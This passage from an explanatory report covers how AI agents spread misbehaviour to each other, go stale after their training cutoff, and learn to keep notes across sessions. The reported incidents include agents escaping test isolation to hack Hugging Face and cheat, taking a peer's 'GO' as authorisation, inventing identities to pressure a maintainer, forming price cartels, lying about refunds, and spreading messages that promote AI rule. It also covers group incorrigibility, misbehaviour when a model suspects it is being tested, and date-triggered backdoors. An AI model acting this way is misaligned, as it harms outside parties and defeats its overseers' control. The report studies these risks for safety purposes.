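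Evidence from business simulations is also uneven, with no sign of steady improvement from one model release to the next. Andon Labs, which runs Vending-Bench Arena, reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and had stopped lying about refunds. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, though twelve runs are too few for a precise comparison. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes Opus 5 breaking truces with rivals and inventing supplier bids.

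Outsiders have little evidence beyond Vending-Bench Arena of how agents treat their peers. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that it is almost the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. The one exception he names is a set of basic capability tests for Opus 5.

Anderson also warns that the desired properties are in tension. Developers want agents that resist exploitation without starting fights, and that cooperate without colluding. If the office assistant accepts everything the ordering agent writes, the firm will overpay for paper. If it treats every late delivery as an attack, it may cancel an order that the office needs. If the two agents cooperate very closely, they might settle a disputed invoice without showing it to the office manager, who would have wanted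 to see it.

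## How misbehaviour spreads from one agent to another

Agents can come to share a bad habit in three ways. One agent can pick it up from another by persuasion or example. For instance, the supplier's ordering agent might tell the office assistant that other firms' assistants approve small price differences without asking anyone, and the assistant might start doing so too. Assistants at a hundred firms could also make the same mistake without any contact, because they run on the same model and receive the same badly worded invoice. Or one agent could save a shortcut in a shared folder, where an agent on a different task finds it a week later and uses it. Each route needs its own defence, because teaching agents to resist persuasion, for example, won't stop them from misreading an invoice.

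### Copies that fail together

Suppose 100 agents each have a 1 percent chance of failing at a task. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one agent fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the agents are identical in every respect, they either all fail or all succeed.

| | 100 independent agents | 100 identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
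| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

Identical agents are safer than different ones when a single failure does all the damage, as when one agent publishes a password. They are much more dangerous when the harm requires many failures at once, or when agents are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. If one agent makes an error in 1 percent of cases and a second agent independently misses 1 percent of those errors, an error gets through in 1 case in 10,000. If the second agent fails whenever the first does, it catches nothing, and an error gets through in 1 case in 100.

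Real copies fall between these extremes, depending on what causes their failures. A model chooses its words partly at random, so copies with the same weights can fail independently if the failures come from unlucky choices. But if a particular input causes the failures, every copy that reads it is likely to fail. Anderson describes agents that all work in an AI company's shared code or visit the same popular website, where one harmful feature could affect all of them. He recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. He also points out that such a failure doesn't require a hidden long-term goal. Evidence that a model has no stable bad goal therefore can't rule out many copies misbehaving at once.

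### What a competitive game does to its players

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) tested whether contact with other agents changes a model's stated values. Three agents played five rounds of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma. In each round they exchanged short messages, then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent. Before and after the game, the researchers asked the agents yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, including agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others). They scored each trait as the share of an agent's answers that matched it.

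In some games, all three players had the same neutral instructions. In others, one had neutral instructions, one was told to value cooperation, and one was told to win by any means, including lying. The table shows the change in the neutral player's Machiavellianism score, in percentage points. The last two columns come from games with mixed instructions in which the researchers also tried two remedies.

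| Model | All neutral | Mixed players | Mixed, instructions repeated | Mixed, instructions and traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |

The malicious opponent strongly affected Llama and DeepSeek but hardly affected the other two models. Results on the other traits were also mixed. For example, Llama became less agreeable, while gpt-oss became more willing to cooperate with other AI systems. "Contagion" is also a loose term for the changes in the all-neutral games, where no agent had set out to behave badly and competition alone may have caused them.

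Repeating the original instructions before every turn made matters worse. Chang and colleagues argue that the instructions leave out much of what makes a model cooperative, such as its agreeableness. A simpler explanation may be that the neutral instructions began by describing the agent as a competitive game player, so each repetition emphasised competition again.

The proposed remedy adds statements of the traits that the model showed most strongly before the game. An agent that had agreed with at least 85 percent of the statements about agreeableness might be reminded that it believes in treating people with kindness and respect. This remedy scored much better, but the reminders came from the same collection of statements as the test questions, so some of the improvement may come from the agent agreeing with something it has just read. A stronger test would measure whether the reminders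 also make agents behave better in a later task.

The model's weights stayed the same, so any change in its behaviour lasted only as long as the conversation. Such a change can spread further only if an agent saves something or passes it on.

### Messages designed to spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that make an agent pass them on. They wrote instructions promoting a cause, had a language model produce variations, and kept those that spread best. The causes included harmless ones, such as whale welfare, and harmful ones, such as AI rule over humans.

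In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them had instructions to promote a cause to the others by private message. The researchers counted the cause as having spread to another agent only if that agent's memory file clearly promoted it at the end. When the cause was AI rule, it spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes spread more widely. Spread was much weaker when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

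In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their context between meetings, so an idea had to survive in files. If an infected agent meets k others and infects each with probability p, it infects k · p of them on average, and the idea spreads through a large network when

k · p > 1

In tests of messages that told agents to carry out an action, most infected agents copied the message into the file that the software loads as their standing instructions. These agents infected the next agent 55 percent of the time, so the number of infected agents would grow if each had two meetings with other agents. Agents that saved the message elsewhere often failed to notice it when they started their next session. They infected the next agent only 17 percent of the time and would each need six meetings for the number to grow.

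Ideas also changed as they spread. A message about American dominance became one about the agents' dependence on Linux computers, because each agent retold it in its own words. The messages that lasted included instructions to copy them exactly.

Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk real but currently limited. A short paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas made them almost completely immune, even when the researchers developed new messages to get around it. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message from their files. Agents without a task or a defined role were easier to infect, though tasks protected agents mostly by distracting them from passing the message on. The researchers also built an imitation of a social network for agents, but the same method of developing messages produced none that spread successfully there. Agents seemed more distrustful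 in that setting, and unrelated posts diluted the messages.

A warning may do less against influence that agents can't recognise. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a prompt containing text with no apparent connection to the concept it was meant to make the agent favour. The resulting bias passed through a network of six agents, weakening but persisting. Anderson notes that such influence would be much harder to filter or monitor than open persuasion.

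In both studies, researchers planted the ideas. The results show how an idea could spread once an agent has it, but not how often agents in ordinary use would come up with an idea that others would adopt.

### Notes between runs meant to be separate

In July 2026, agents that were not trying to spread a cause influenced each other on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and use security flaws. Each agent had to break into a test program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they instead exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21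 July. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the episode a significant security incident.

The messages had begun in May, during training. An agent that couldn't find a file left a note asking for it on a service that all the agents used to install software. Other agents found these notes and added their own, until the service worked as a message board. After heavy use by agents crashed the service, OpenAI rebuilt it in early July, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents in the security tests had set up a new board.

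OpenAI had trained the main model involved while the earlier board existed, so its training was not fully stateless. An agent in one episode could read what an agent in another had written. OpenAI also believes that training with subagents contributed to the behaviour.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

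Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. METR found that they joined because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Anderson quotes one agent's reason for continuing as "peers doing it". OpenAI describes another case in which an agent stopped because it had no permission to attack an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Unlike a saved note that has lost its source, this message visibly came from a peer, which had no authority to approve the attack.

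Some agents read the board and left without joining in, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Peers strongly influenced agents' behaviour but did not fully determine it.

When the attack began, over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined it. This is weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would react to its peers, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board were often already looking for a way to cheat. Many also faced tasks that seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Such tasks led many agents to search for a way around them, the board put these agents in contact, and their peers' example then gave them a reason to continue. The investigation cannot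 show how much each step contributed.

The test conditions also differed from those of a commercial product. OpenAI said in its original statement, quoted in ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*, that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". In these tests, the company had not applied its usual product safeguards or run its chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning models write as they work. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the standing instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make such attacks over 100 times less common.

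Missing monitors only partly explain what happened. According to OpenAI's technical report, ordinary security software raised an alert on 27 June. The staff who investigated saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop.

A smaller incident came to light in August. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

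One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. The 10 runs are therefore not independent failures, so 10/122 is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate in a new test.

AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible within the rules, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed the situation was real.

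The warning that worked for Papadopoulos and colleagues told agents to beware of ideas that promote their own spread. It might help less in incidents like these two, because the notes offered agents help with their own tasks and so might not seem like something to resist. Properly separating the agents would have blocked the messages regardless of their content.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

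Outside such tests, agents often share an environment. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents in a live setting where they could talk to each other and to people. The agents had persistent memory and email accounts, and could run commands on their own virtual machines. They could also edit the files containing their instructions, so a conversation could change how an agent behaved later. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

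The study describes eleven cases, including agents that obeyed people other than their owners, revealed sensitive information or passed unsafe practices to other agents. In one case, a researcher asked someone else's agent to keep a secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email. After the researcher kept asking and approved a drastic alternative, the agent reset its email set-up and lost access to its mail, which harmed its owner to protect the researcher's secret.

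Here, several conditions missing from training were present at once. The agent met a person who was not its principal, had power over a system that someone else relied on, and could carry what it learned into later sessions. The researchers did not vary these conditions one at a time, so the study cannot separate their effects. It also does not estimate how often agents fail. The participants were looking for failures, and the set-up went against OpenClaw's advice not to let several untrusted people use one agent. The agents rarely acted on their own initiative, so people started most of the events.

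### When every agent stops but the group does not

Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can be collectively incorrigible even if each one is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. An owner who sees a problem spreading may therefore struggle to stop the group, although the result does not imply that every group of corrigible agents will be hard to stop.

An invented example shows one way misbehaviour could spread between agents. An AI office assistant, a bookkeeping agent and a scheduling agent share a task list. The office manager tells the assistant to stop a payment, so it stops and puts the task back on the list as unfinished. The bookkeeping agent picks it up. When the manager stops that agent too, the scheduling agent takes over and sends the money. Every agent obeyed the orders it received, and testing each one alone would have found nothing wrong.

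In this example, the failure occurs because an order to stop reaches only one agent, agents take over one another's unfinished work, and the list doesn't distinguish cancelled tasks from unfinished ones. Changing any of these conditions would prevent the failure. For instance, the manager could send the order to all three agents or mark the payment as cancelled.

Ordering every agent to stop becomes less reliable as the group grows. If each of 100 agents has a 99 percent chance of obeying, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them stop is only 37 percent. If the agents all behaved identically, that chance would be 99 percent, but in the remaining 1 percent of cases none would stop. Since its incident, OpenAI has been developing tools that let staff halt whole groups of test runs at once, without relying on any agent to obey.

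## What happens when the world moves on after the training cutoff

A model can become outdated even if its weights, its notes and the agents around it stay the same. The office assistant's training data contain nothing about the new tax rate or the finance manager's departure. The model may state old facts, doubt new ones, follow rules that no longer apply, or behave differently just because the date has changed. Most published evidence on these effects concerns accuracy rather than alignment.

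### Why a model's sense of the present lags

Training a large model takes weeks or months and costs a great deal, so companies do it only periodically. In June 2026 the technology site Stuff reported that GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's leading model, had a knowledge cutoff of 1 December 2025. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that the gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking, but a model's knowledge still becomes more outdated for as long as a firm uses it.

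Training data also contains relatively little about recent events, because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo2, an open family of models whose training data ran to December 2023. In phrases of the form "In [year]", the most common year was 2008 in the data for the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the data for the second. When asked for the current year, the pretrained models gave answers that averaged between 2011 and 2016. After fine-tuning on example answers in which 2023 was the most common year, the models answered 2023.

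A model also has a sense of the present in its grammar. After the words "In 2021 there", it has to choose between "was" and "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues take the implied current year to be the first year y for which

p_y(past tense) < p_y(present or future tense)

They then told models what year it was, using 351 target years between 1900 and 2250. A small OLMo2 model trained to use such statements gave the right year in 94.6 percent of cases, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7 percent. The best of the other models they tested gave every year correctly and used the matching tense in 53.3 percent of cases. A model can therefore give today's date correctly and still write as if it were earlier.

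Models can also be wrong about their own cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested Grok-4 on dated events and found that its knowledge ended in late 2024, which fits its developer's statement. The cutoff Grok-4 stated was November 2023. The paper dates the model's release to August 2025, when its knowledge was about nine months old, rather than the 21 months implied by the cutoff it stated.

### Old facts stated with confidence

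*RealFactBench* (2025) measured how well models check claims from before and after their cutoff. GPT-4o, now an old model, was 70.07 percent accurate on items from before 2024 and 48.74 percent accurate on items from after the start of 2025. The newer claims may also have been harder, so the cutoff may not explain the whole drop. Models seldom warn users that their knowledge may be out of date. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, they acknowledged their cutoff in fewer than 30 percent of cases on average. Yi-large did so more than 95 percent of the time, which suggests that training can teach models to do this.

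Web search can supply the missing facts if the system uses it. On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, a journalist at Wired asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen." Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) argues that the fault lay in the decision about when to search, because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. More news coverage by then might also have helped. But Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Google's chatbot and Claude got the story right in the original test, so the news was already available.

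Deciding when to search is hard because an outdated fact looks the same to the model as a current one. The office assistant remembers a tax rate and has no particular reason to doubt it. If the rate is outdated, its answer will be inaccurate, and it will also be dishonest if the assistant tells the office manager that it has checked the rate when it hasn't.

After the assistant learns the new rate, the budget it calculated in March still uses the old one. *MemShift* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory, therefore tests separately whether a system detects a change and whether it corrects the conclusions it drew from the old fact.

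How quickly an agent recovers from a shift also matters. *ShiftBench* (Zhang, 2026) compared ways of managing an agent's memory by their accuracy over a long history and by their recovery after a shift. On one dataset of long conversations, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.30 for simple word-matching methods when an interruption caused the shift, and 60 percent of pairs changed order. On a second dataset the correlation was 0.02, so overall accuracy was almost useless for predicting recovery. A firm that picks a memory system by its average score could therefore get one that does badly in the weeks after a tax change. ShiftBench measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether an agent also resumes its good conduct after a shift.

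### True news taken for fiction

A model can also encounter a new fact and reject it. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 without an internet connection. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it accused him of trickery when he told it the year was 2025. It accepted the date and apologised once it could go online.

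Web access did not always convince a model that the world had changed since its training cutoff. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from early 2026, reports that Gemini 3 found the right answer when asked who led the US Department of War, but the visible summary of its reasoning described the search results as suggesting "alternate reality or satire". On another question, the model concluded that somebody was probably testing it with simulated results. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a similar case, in which the model edited a factual newsletter about AI as if it were fiction, partly because it believed that GPT-5 did not exist. These are anecdotes about one generation of one company's models, and *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* says that the final answers were nearly always reasonable.

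An invented example shows how such a belief could arise from sound reasoning and one bad assumption. While checking a payment, the office assistant reads a true report that the supplier's bank has collapsed. Before reading it, the assistant puts the chance that it is in a test at 30 percent. It expects to meet a headline this surprising in 12 percent of tests, because test designers make things up, but in only 2 percent of real sessions. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a test is now

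P(test | headline) = (0.3 × 0.12) / (0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.72

The 2 percent assumption is wrong because it comes from an assistant that thinks its training ended last week and so expects few surprises. Over eighteen months, banks fail and governments fall. If the assistant allowed for that time and expected such a headline in 10 percent of real sessions, the result would be only 34 percent.

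The difference could change what the assistant does. Suppose it gives finishing the payment a value of 4 points and paying the wrong account a harm of 10, and counts the harm only if the situation is real. If it believes the account is wrong and puts the chance of a test at 30 percent, the expected harm is 0.7 × 10, or 7 points, which is more than 4, so it stops. At 72 percent, the expected harm is only 2.8 points, so it pays.

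A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better in order to pass, but it can also behave worse. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, from researchers at Google DeepMind, reports that Gemini sometimes took undesired actions in behavioural tests while reasoning that the situation was artificial. In some cases, this reasoning made such actions more common. Gemini typically treated the situation as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means or as a simulation without consequences, and did not recognise it as a test of its alignment.

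That is evidence about alignment, but a surprising date or headline did not cause Gemini's suspicion there. Nobody seems to have measured the full sequence, in which true recent news leads a model to believe it is being tested and that belief makes it behave worse.

### Rules and authorities that change

A model can know about a change and still act on the norms it learned earlier. Suppose a law that takes effect in April requires firms to tell employees before an AI system reads employees' email. If the assistant keeps sorting inboxes as it did in January, it breaks the law by doing what its training rewarded. If a law becomes looser, an assistant that still follows the old norms refuses things that are now allowed, which is usually less harmful.

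Developers also change their rules. On 22 January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. It replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. Under it, Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. On 29 October OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values and retired much of the detailed guidance on style.

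Publishing a revised Model Spec does not change models that have already been trained. A model that finished training in the summer of 2026 could have learned from the earlier Model Spec, or perhaps from drafts of the new one, but not from the published revision. A firm that keeps using that model for another year also keeps the older norms. The model may behave just as it did in its safety tests and still depart from what OpenAI now wants, so whether it counts as misaligned depends on the standard used.

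The people authorised to give an assistant orders can also change. Accepting human correction is good behaviour only if the person giving it is authorised to do so. If the finance manager leaves her job in May and writes from a private address in June to stop a payment, the assistant should not simply obey her, although it would have been right to do so in April.

A firm can add new rules and the names of new managers to the assistant's instructions, and that may be enough for a clear rule such as a changed spending limit. Broader norms may be harder to update this way. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compared models' predictions of survey answers in various countries with the real answers from different years. Without a date in the prompt, the newest survey was the closest match in only 46 to 48 percent of cases, though chance would give a third or less because there were at least three surveys to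 choose from. The stronger evidence is that naming a year improved 20 to 44 percent of the predictions and made a similar share worse.

*ChronoCulture* measures how accurately models describe people's norms. A model could describe current attitudes to privacy perfectly and still read email that it shouldn't, or describe them inaccurately and still behave well. There is little direct evidence on how long models keep following outdated norms.

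### Behaviour that depends on the date

The time-related risk that safety researchers have studied longest is the deliberately planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, sets off. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models could tell past events from future ones, and that researchers could train models to act on the difference. News from after the cutoff makes a good trigger for an attacker because it is absent from the training data and certain to turn up in use. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite two more studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which a change of year could set off planted behaviour. Because researchers planted the behaviour deliberately in all these studies, the results don't show whether ordinary training would produce it.

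Two studies from 2026 tested ordinary models with nothing planted in them. The software that passes a request to a model often inserts the current date without the user's knowledge. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same questions with each date in 2024 in turn. A model's accuracy differed between its best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on maths problems, although the right answers did not depend on the date.

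The variation looks like noise, and the best and worst of 366 results will differ a good deal by chance alone. No date was consistently good or bad across models or subjects, and rewording the system prompt changed one model's accuracy about as much as changing the date did. The models were probably reacting to a small change in the text, not to the passage of time.

*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) included tests closer to alignment. The researchers collected 786 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, that had worked on a small Llama model when the date was 26 April 2026. All of them worked again with that date, but only 68 to 85 percent worked with eight other dates between 2024 and 2026. Because the researchers had selected attacks that succeeded with one date, changing the date could only lower the success rate. They did not test whether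 attacks that had failed with the original date would succeed with another, so the other dates did not necessarily make the model safer.

They also tested six models, not selected by earlier results, on harmless requests that sound dangerous. No realistic date significantly changed how often a model refused them. The date affected monitoring slightly more. Zahran and colleagues used a single date when training classifiers to detect harmful prompts from the Llama model's internal activity. On average, the classifiers missed 2.4 percent of harmful prompts with that date and 3.7 to 4.4 percent with certain dates in December and January. A monitor that a firm sets up in April could therefore miss more harmful prompts in winter, even if the firm changes nothing.

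Impossible dates did more damage. The researchers searched all years from 0 to 9999 for the most disruptive dates and found some that lowered two Llama models' accuracy by up to 36.5 points. The models often refused to answer and questioned the date, and one objected that "the current year is 3846". Realistic dates did not significantly reduce accuracy compared with the baseline date. These experiments covered refusals, jailbreaks and monitors in fairly small open models, so they provide little evidence about whether a larger agent remains honest or accepts correction as the years pass.

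Zahran and colleagues examined eleven evaluation systems, found that none fixed the date by default, and recommend fixing and recording it. A fixed date makes a test repeatable, but the office assistant sees a new date every day, so a safety test should also cover dates well after release. Developers can easily set the clock forward, but they can't supply next year's news, and a model would be right to treat invented headlines as fiction. They could instead give last year's model this year's real news and check whether it still behaves well, though the result might not hold for its successor.

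## Training environments that span several sessions

Developers can add persistent memory to a training environment, though they can't add events that haven't happened yet. They link several tasks so that later ones need information from earlier ones, and give the agent a place to keep notes. They clear the agent's context between tasks, which makes each task a separate session. They then score the whole sequence as one episode, so the agent does well only if it writes useful notes and reads them back.

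### Six purchases in one episode

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (September 2026) describes Coding Agent Memory Gym, a set of four environments. The agent shops, repairs software, answers research questions or develops machine-learning models. Shopping shows the design most clearly. The researchers generated its tasks from 720 products, and each episode consists of six purchases:

1. A simulated customer asks for a product, and the agent searches an imitation online shop and buys one.
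2. The environment checks the purchase. A wrong one ends the episode.
3. After a correct purchase, the agent writes a continuation file of at most 8,192 bytes. It can also keep other notes.
4. The environment clears the conversation, the browser and the shopping cart. It tells the agent where the continuation file is but doesn't show its contents.
5. The next request arrives, and the agent can read its files before it shops.

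In one task, the customer picks a black phone case in the first session, then asks in the fourth for curtains in a colour that fits the earlier choices. The tasks come in pairs with the same later requests and products but a different earlier choice, so an AI can't pick the right product from the later request alone. In other tasks, a new preference replaces an old one, or a stored preference applies only if the current request doesn't state one.

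The first five correct purchases earn 1/7 each and the sixth earns 2/7, so a perfect episode earns 1. The agent gets no reward for the notes themselves. The training algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which uses a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come. With the settings used here, the value of the agent's action at step t is

Aₜ = (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T) − V(hₜ)

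where the r's are rewards, T is the last step, and V(hₜ) is the critic's prediction from the text the agent can currently see. Later rewards count in full, so a note written in session 1 gets as much credit for the sixth purchase as for an equally rewarded second one.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 12,800 episodes. Its average success rate across the four environments rose from 17.4 to 54.4 percent. In shopping, the share of purchases completed rose from 11.6 to 97.1 percent, while success at software repair rose only from 10.9 to 26.6 percent. The notes contributed to these results. When the researchers emptied the memory files after the context was first cleared and let the agent continue from the same point, success fell by 14.1 percentage points on average and by 29.4 in shopping.

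### Replacing the reward with a teacher

In November 2026, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, replaced the reward with on-policy distillation. A small student model does the tasks and writes the notes, and a larger teacher model, whose weights stay fixed, evaluates every token that the student wrote. The value of token x after the text s is

A = log q(x | s) − log p(x | s)

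where q is the teacher's probability for the token and p is the student's. If the student gave a word a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the value is about +1.1 and training makes the word more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the value is about −2.3 and training makes it less likely. Whether the task succeeds plays no part.

Luo and colleagues also dropped the research questions and added office work and website design. The table gives scores for the 4-billion-weight student and its teacher. The scores are success rates in percent, except for website design, which is scored for quality out of 100.

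| Environment | Untrained | Trained with rewards | Distilled | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 77.3 | 85.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Software repair | 27.3 | 32.0 | 37.5 | 63.3 |
| Machine-learning development | 46.1 | 38.3 | 64.1 | 83.6 |
| Office work | 39.8 | 68.8 | 81.2 | 93.0 |
| Website design | 36.0 | 46.5 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| Average | 45.3 | 54.2 | 64.6 | 76.0 |

The untrained model's shopping score is far higher than in September because the tools and scoring changed, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

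Luo and colleagues attribute distillation's advantage to the teacher evaluating each note directly, whereas a reward depends on an outcome many steps later. As evidence, they report that most of the gain disappeared when they excluded the text of the notes from training, while excluding the same number of random tokens lowered the average only to 63.3.

The method was limited on website design, where the distilled student only matched its teacher while the student trained with rewards did better. A student may also copy its teacher's bad habits. If the teacher tends to leave out where a fact came from, the student will probably learn to do the same.

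### MemoryArena

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a test built on the same principle. It has 701 tasks in shopping, group travel, web search, and maths and physics. In each of the 150 shopping tasks, the agent makes six purchases that must be compatible, such as a television and a stand of the right size. Human annotators checked every chain of products. An extra condition, such as choosing the highest-rated product, leaves only one correct choice in each session.

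Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, got 79 percent of the purchases right but completed only 12 percent of the shopping tasks. If each of the six purchases in a task had an independent 79 percent chance of success, it would have completed about 24 percent of the tasks (0.79⁶). Success fell in later sessions, which helps explain the difference. In group travel, no system planned any trip correctly for everyone in the group. Newer models may do much better.

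Adding memory software to an agent did not reliably help. He et al. think this is partly because the agent and its memory system had never trained together, the gap that Memory Gym is meant to close. The Memory Gym papers used other outside tests, mostly of programming. For example, the distilled student improved from 23.1 to 30.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. These tests don't show whether the student's skill with notes would carry over to linked sessions that somebody else designed.

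### Which session deserves the credit?

A note from session 1 may pay off only in session 6, after many other actions that also affected the result. This is especially awkward for GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. In its usual form, it also divides by the spread of the rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The comparison is unfair once the attempts save different notes.

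In an invented example, a model makes four attempts, A to D, at a six-session office task. In session 1, it saves a supplier's payment terms in attempts A and B but not in C or D. In session 6, it records a new delivery address correctly in A and C but incorrectly in B and D. The average reward across the four attempts is 0.6, and the standard deviation is about 0.32.

| Attempt | Note from session 1 | Work in session 6 | Reward | Compared with all four | Compared with same earlier notes |
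|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saved | Good | 1.0 | +1.26 | +1 |
| B | Saved | Poor | 0.8 | +0.63 | −1 |
| C | Missing | Good | 0.4 | −0.63 | +1 |
| D | Missing | Poor | 0.2 | −1.26 | −1 |

When GRPO compares all four, it reinforces B's mistake in session 6 and discourages C's good work. Some of these errors cancel out over many groups. In this example, good work in session 6 still averages +0.32 and poor work −0.32, but the agent needs many more attempts to learn the difference. If agents with good early notes also tend to become careless later, the errors don't cancel out and training may reward the carelessness.

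*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) adds comparisons like those in the last column. It first runs several attempts through the whole history and compares them as usual. It then picks some sessions at random. For each, it restores the memory that one attempt had just before that session, reruns the session several times from there, and compares only these reruns. Because the reruns all start with the same memory, differences in their scores come from the session itself.

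They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to build memories from long conversations, and scored the memories by how well another model could use them to answer questions. Compared with plain GRPO, the reruns raised the score for overlap with the correct answers from 46.6 to 49.7 out of 100. The share of necessary evidence missing from memory fell from 10.2 to 6.7 percent.

Training on short histories first mattered much more. Yan and colleagues trained on up to 8 sessions, then 16, then 32. Without these stages, the score was only 24.1, and 46.5 percent of the necessary evidence was missing. Mistakes in early sessions had corrupted the memory that later sessions depended on.

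Each rerun is scored immediately after the session, so the score leaves out any harm that happens later. This matters for safety because an agent could save a password in session 2 and reveal it in session 9. Only the noisier comparison of whole histories could penalise the decision to save it.

### What long episodes cost

An episode with many sessions uses more computing power for each final score, so developers can run fewer attempts per task. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) found that groups of four attempts, small enough for a single graphics processor, gave no useful signal when the reward was all or nothing, because all four got the same score. If a model succeeds 10 percent of the time, about 66 percent of groups of four will have identical scores, compared with 19 percent of groups of sixteen.

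The Memory Gym experiments needed little compute because they were small. Each main training run in the September paper used a model with 4 or 9 billion weights and took about a day on six training processors.

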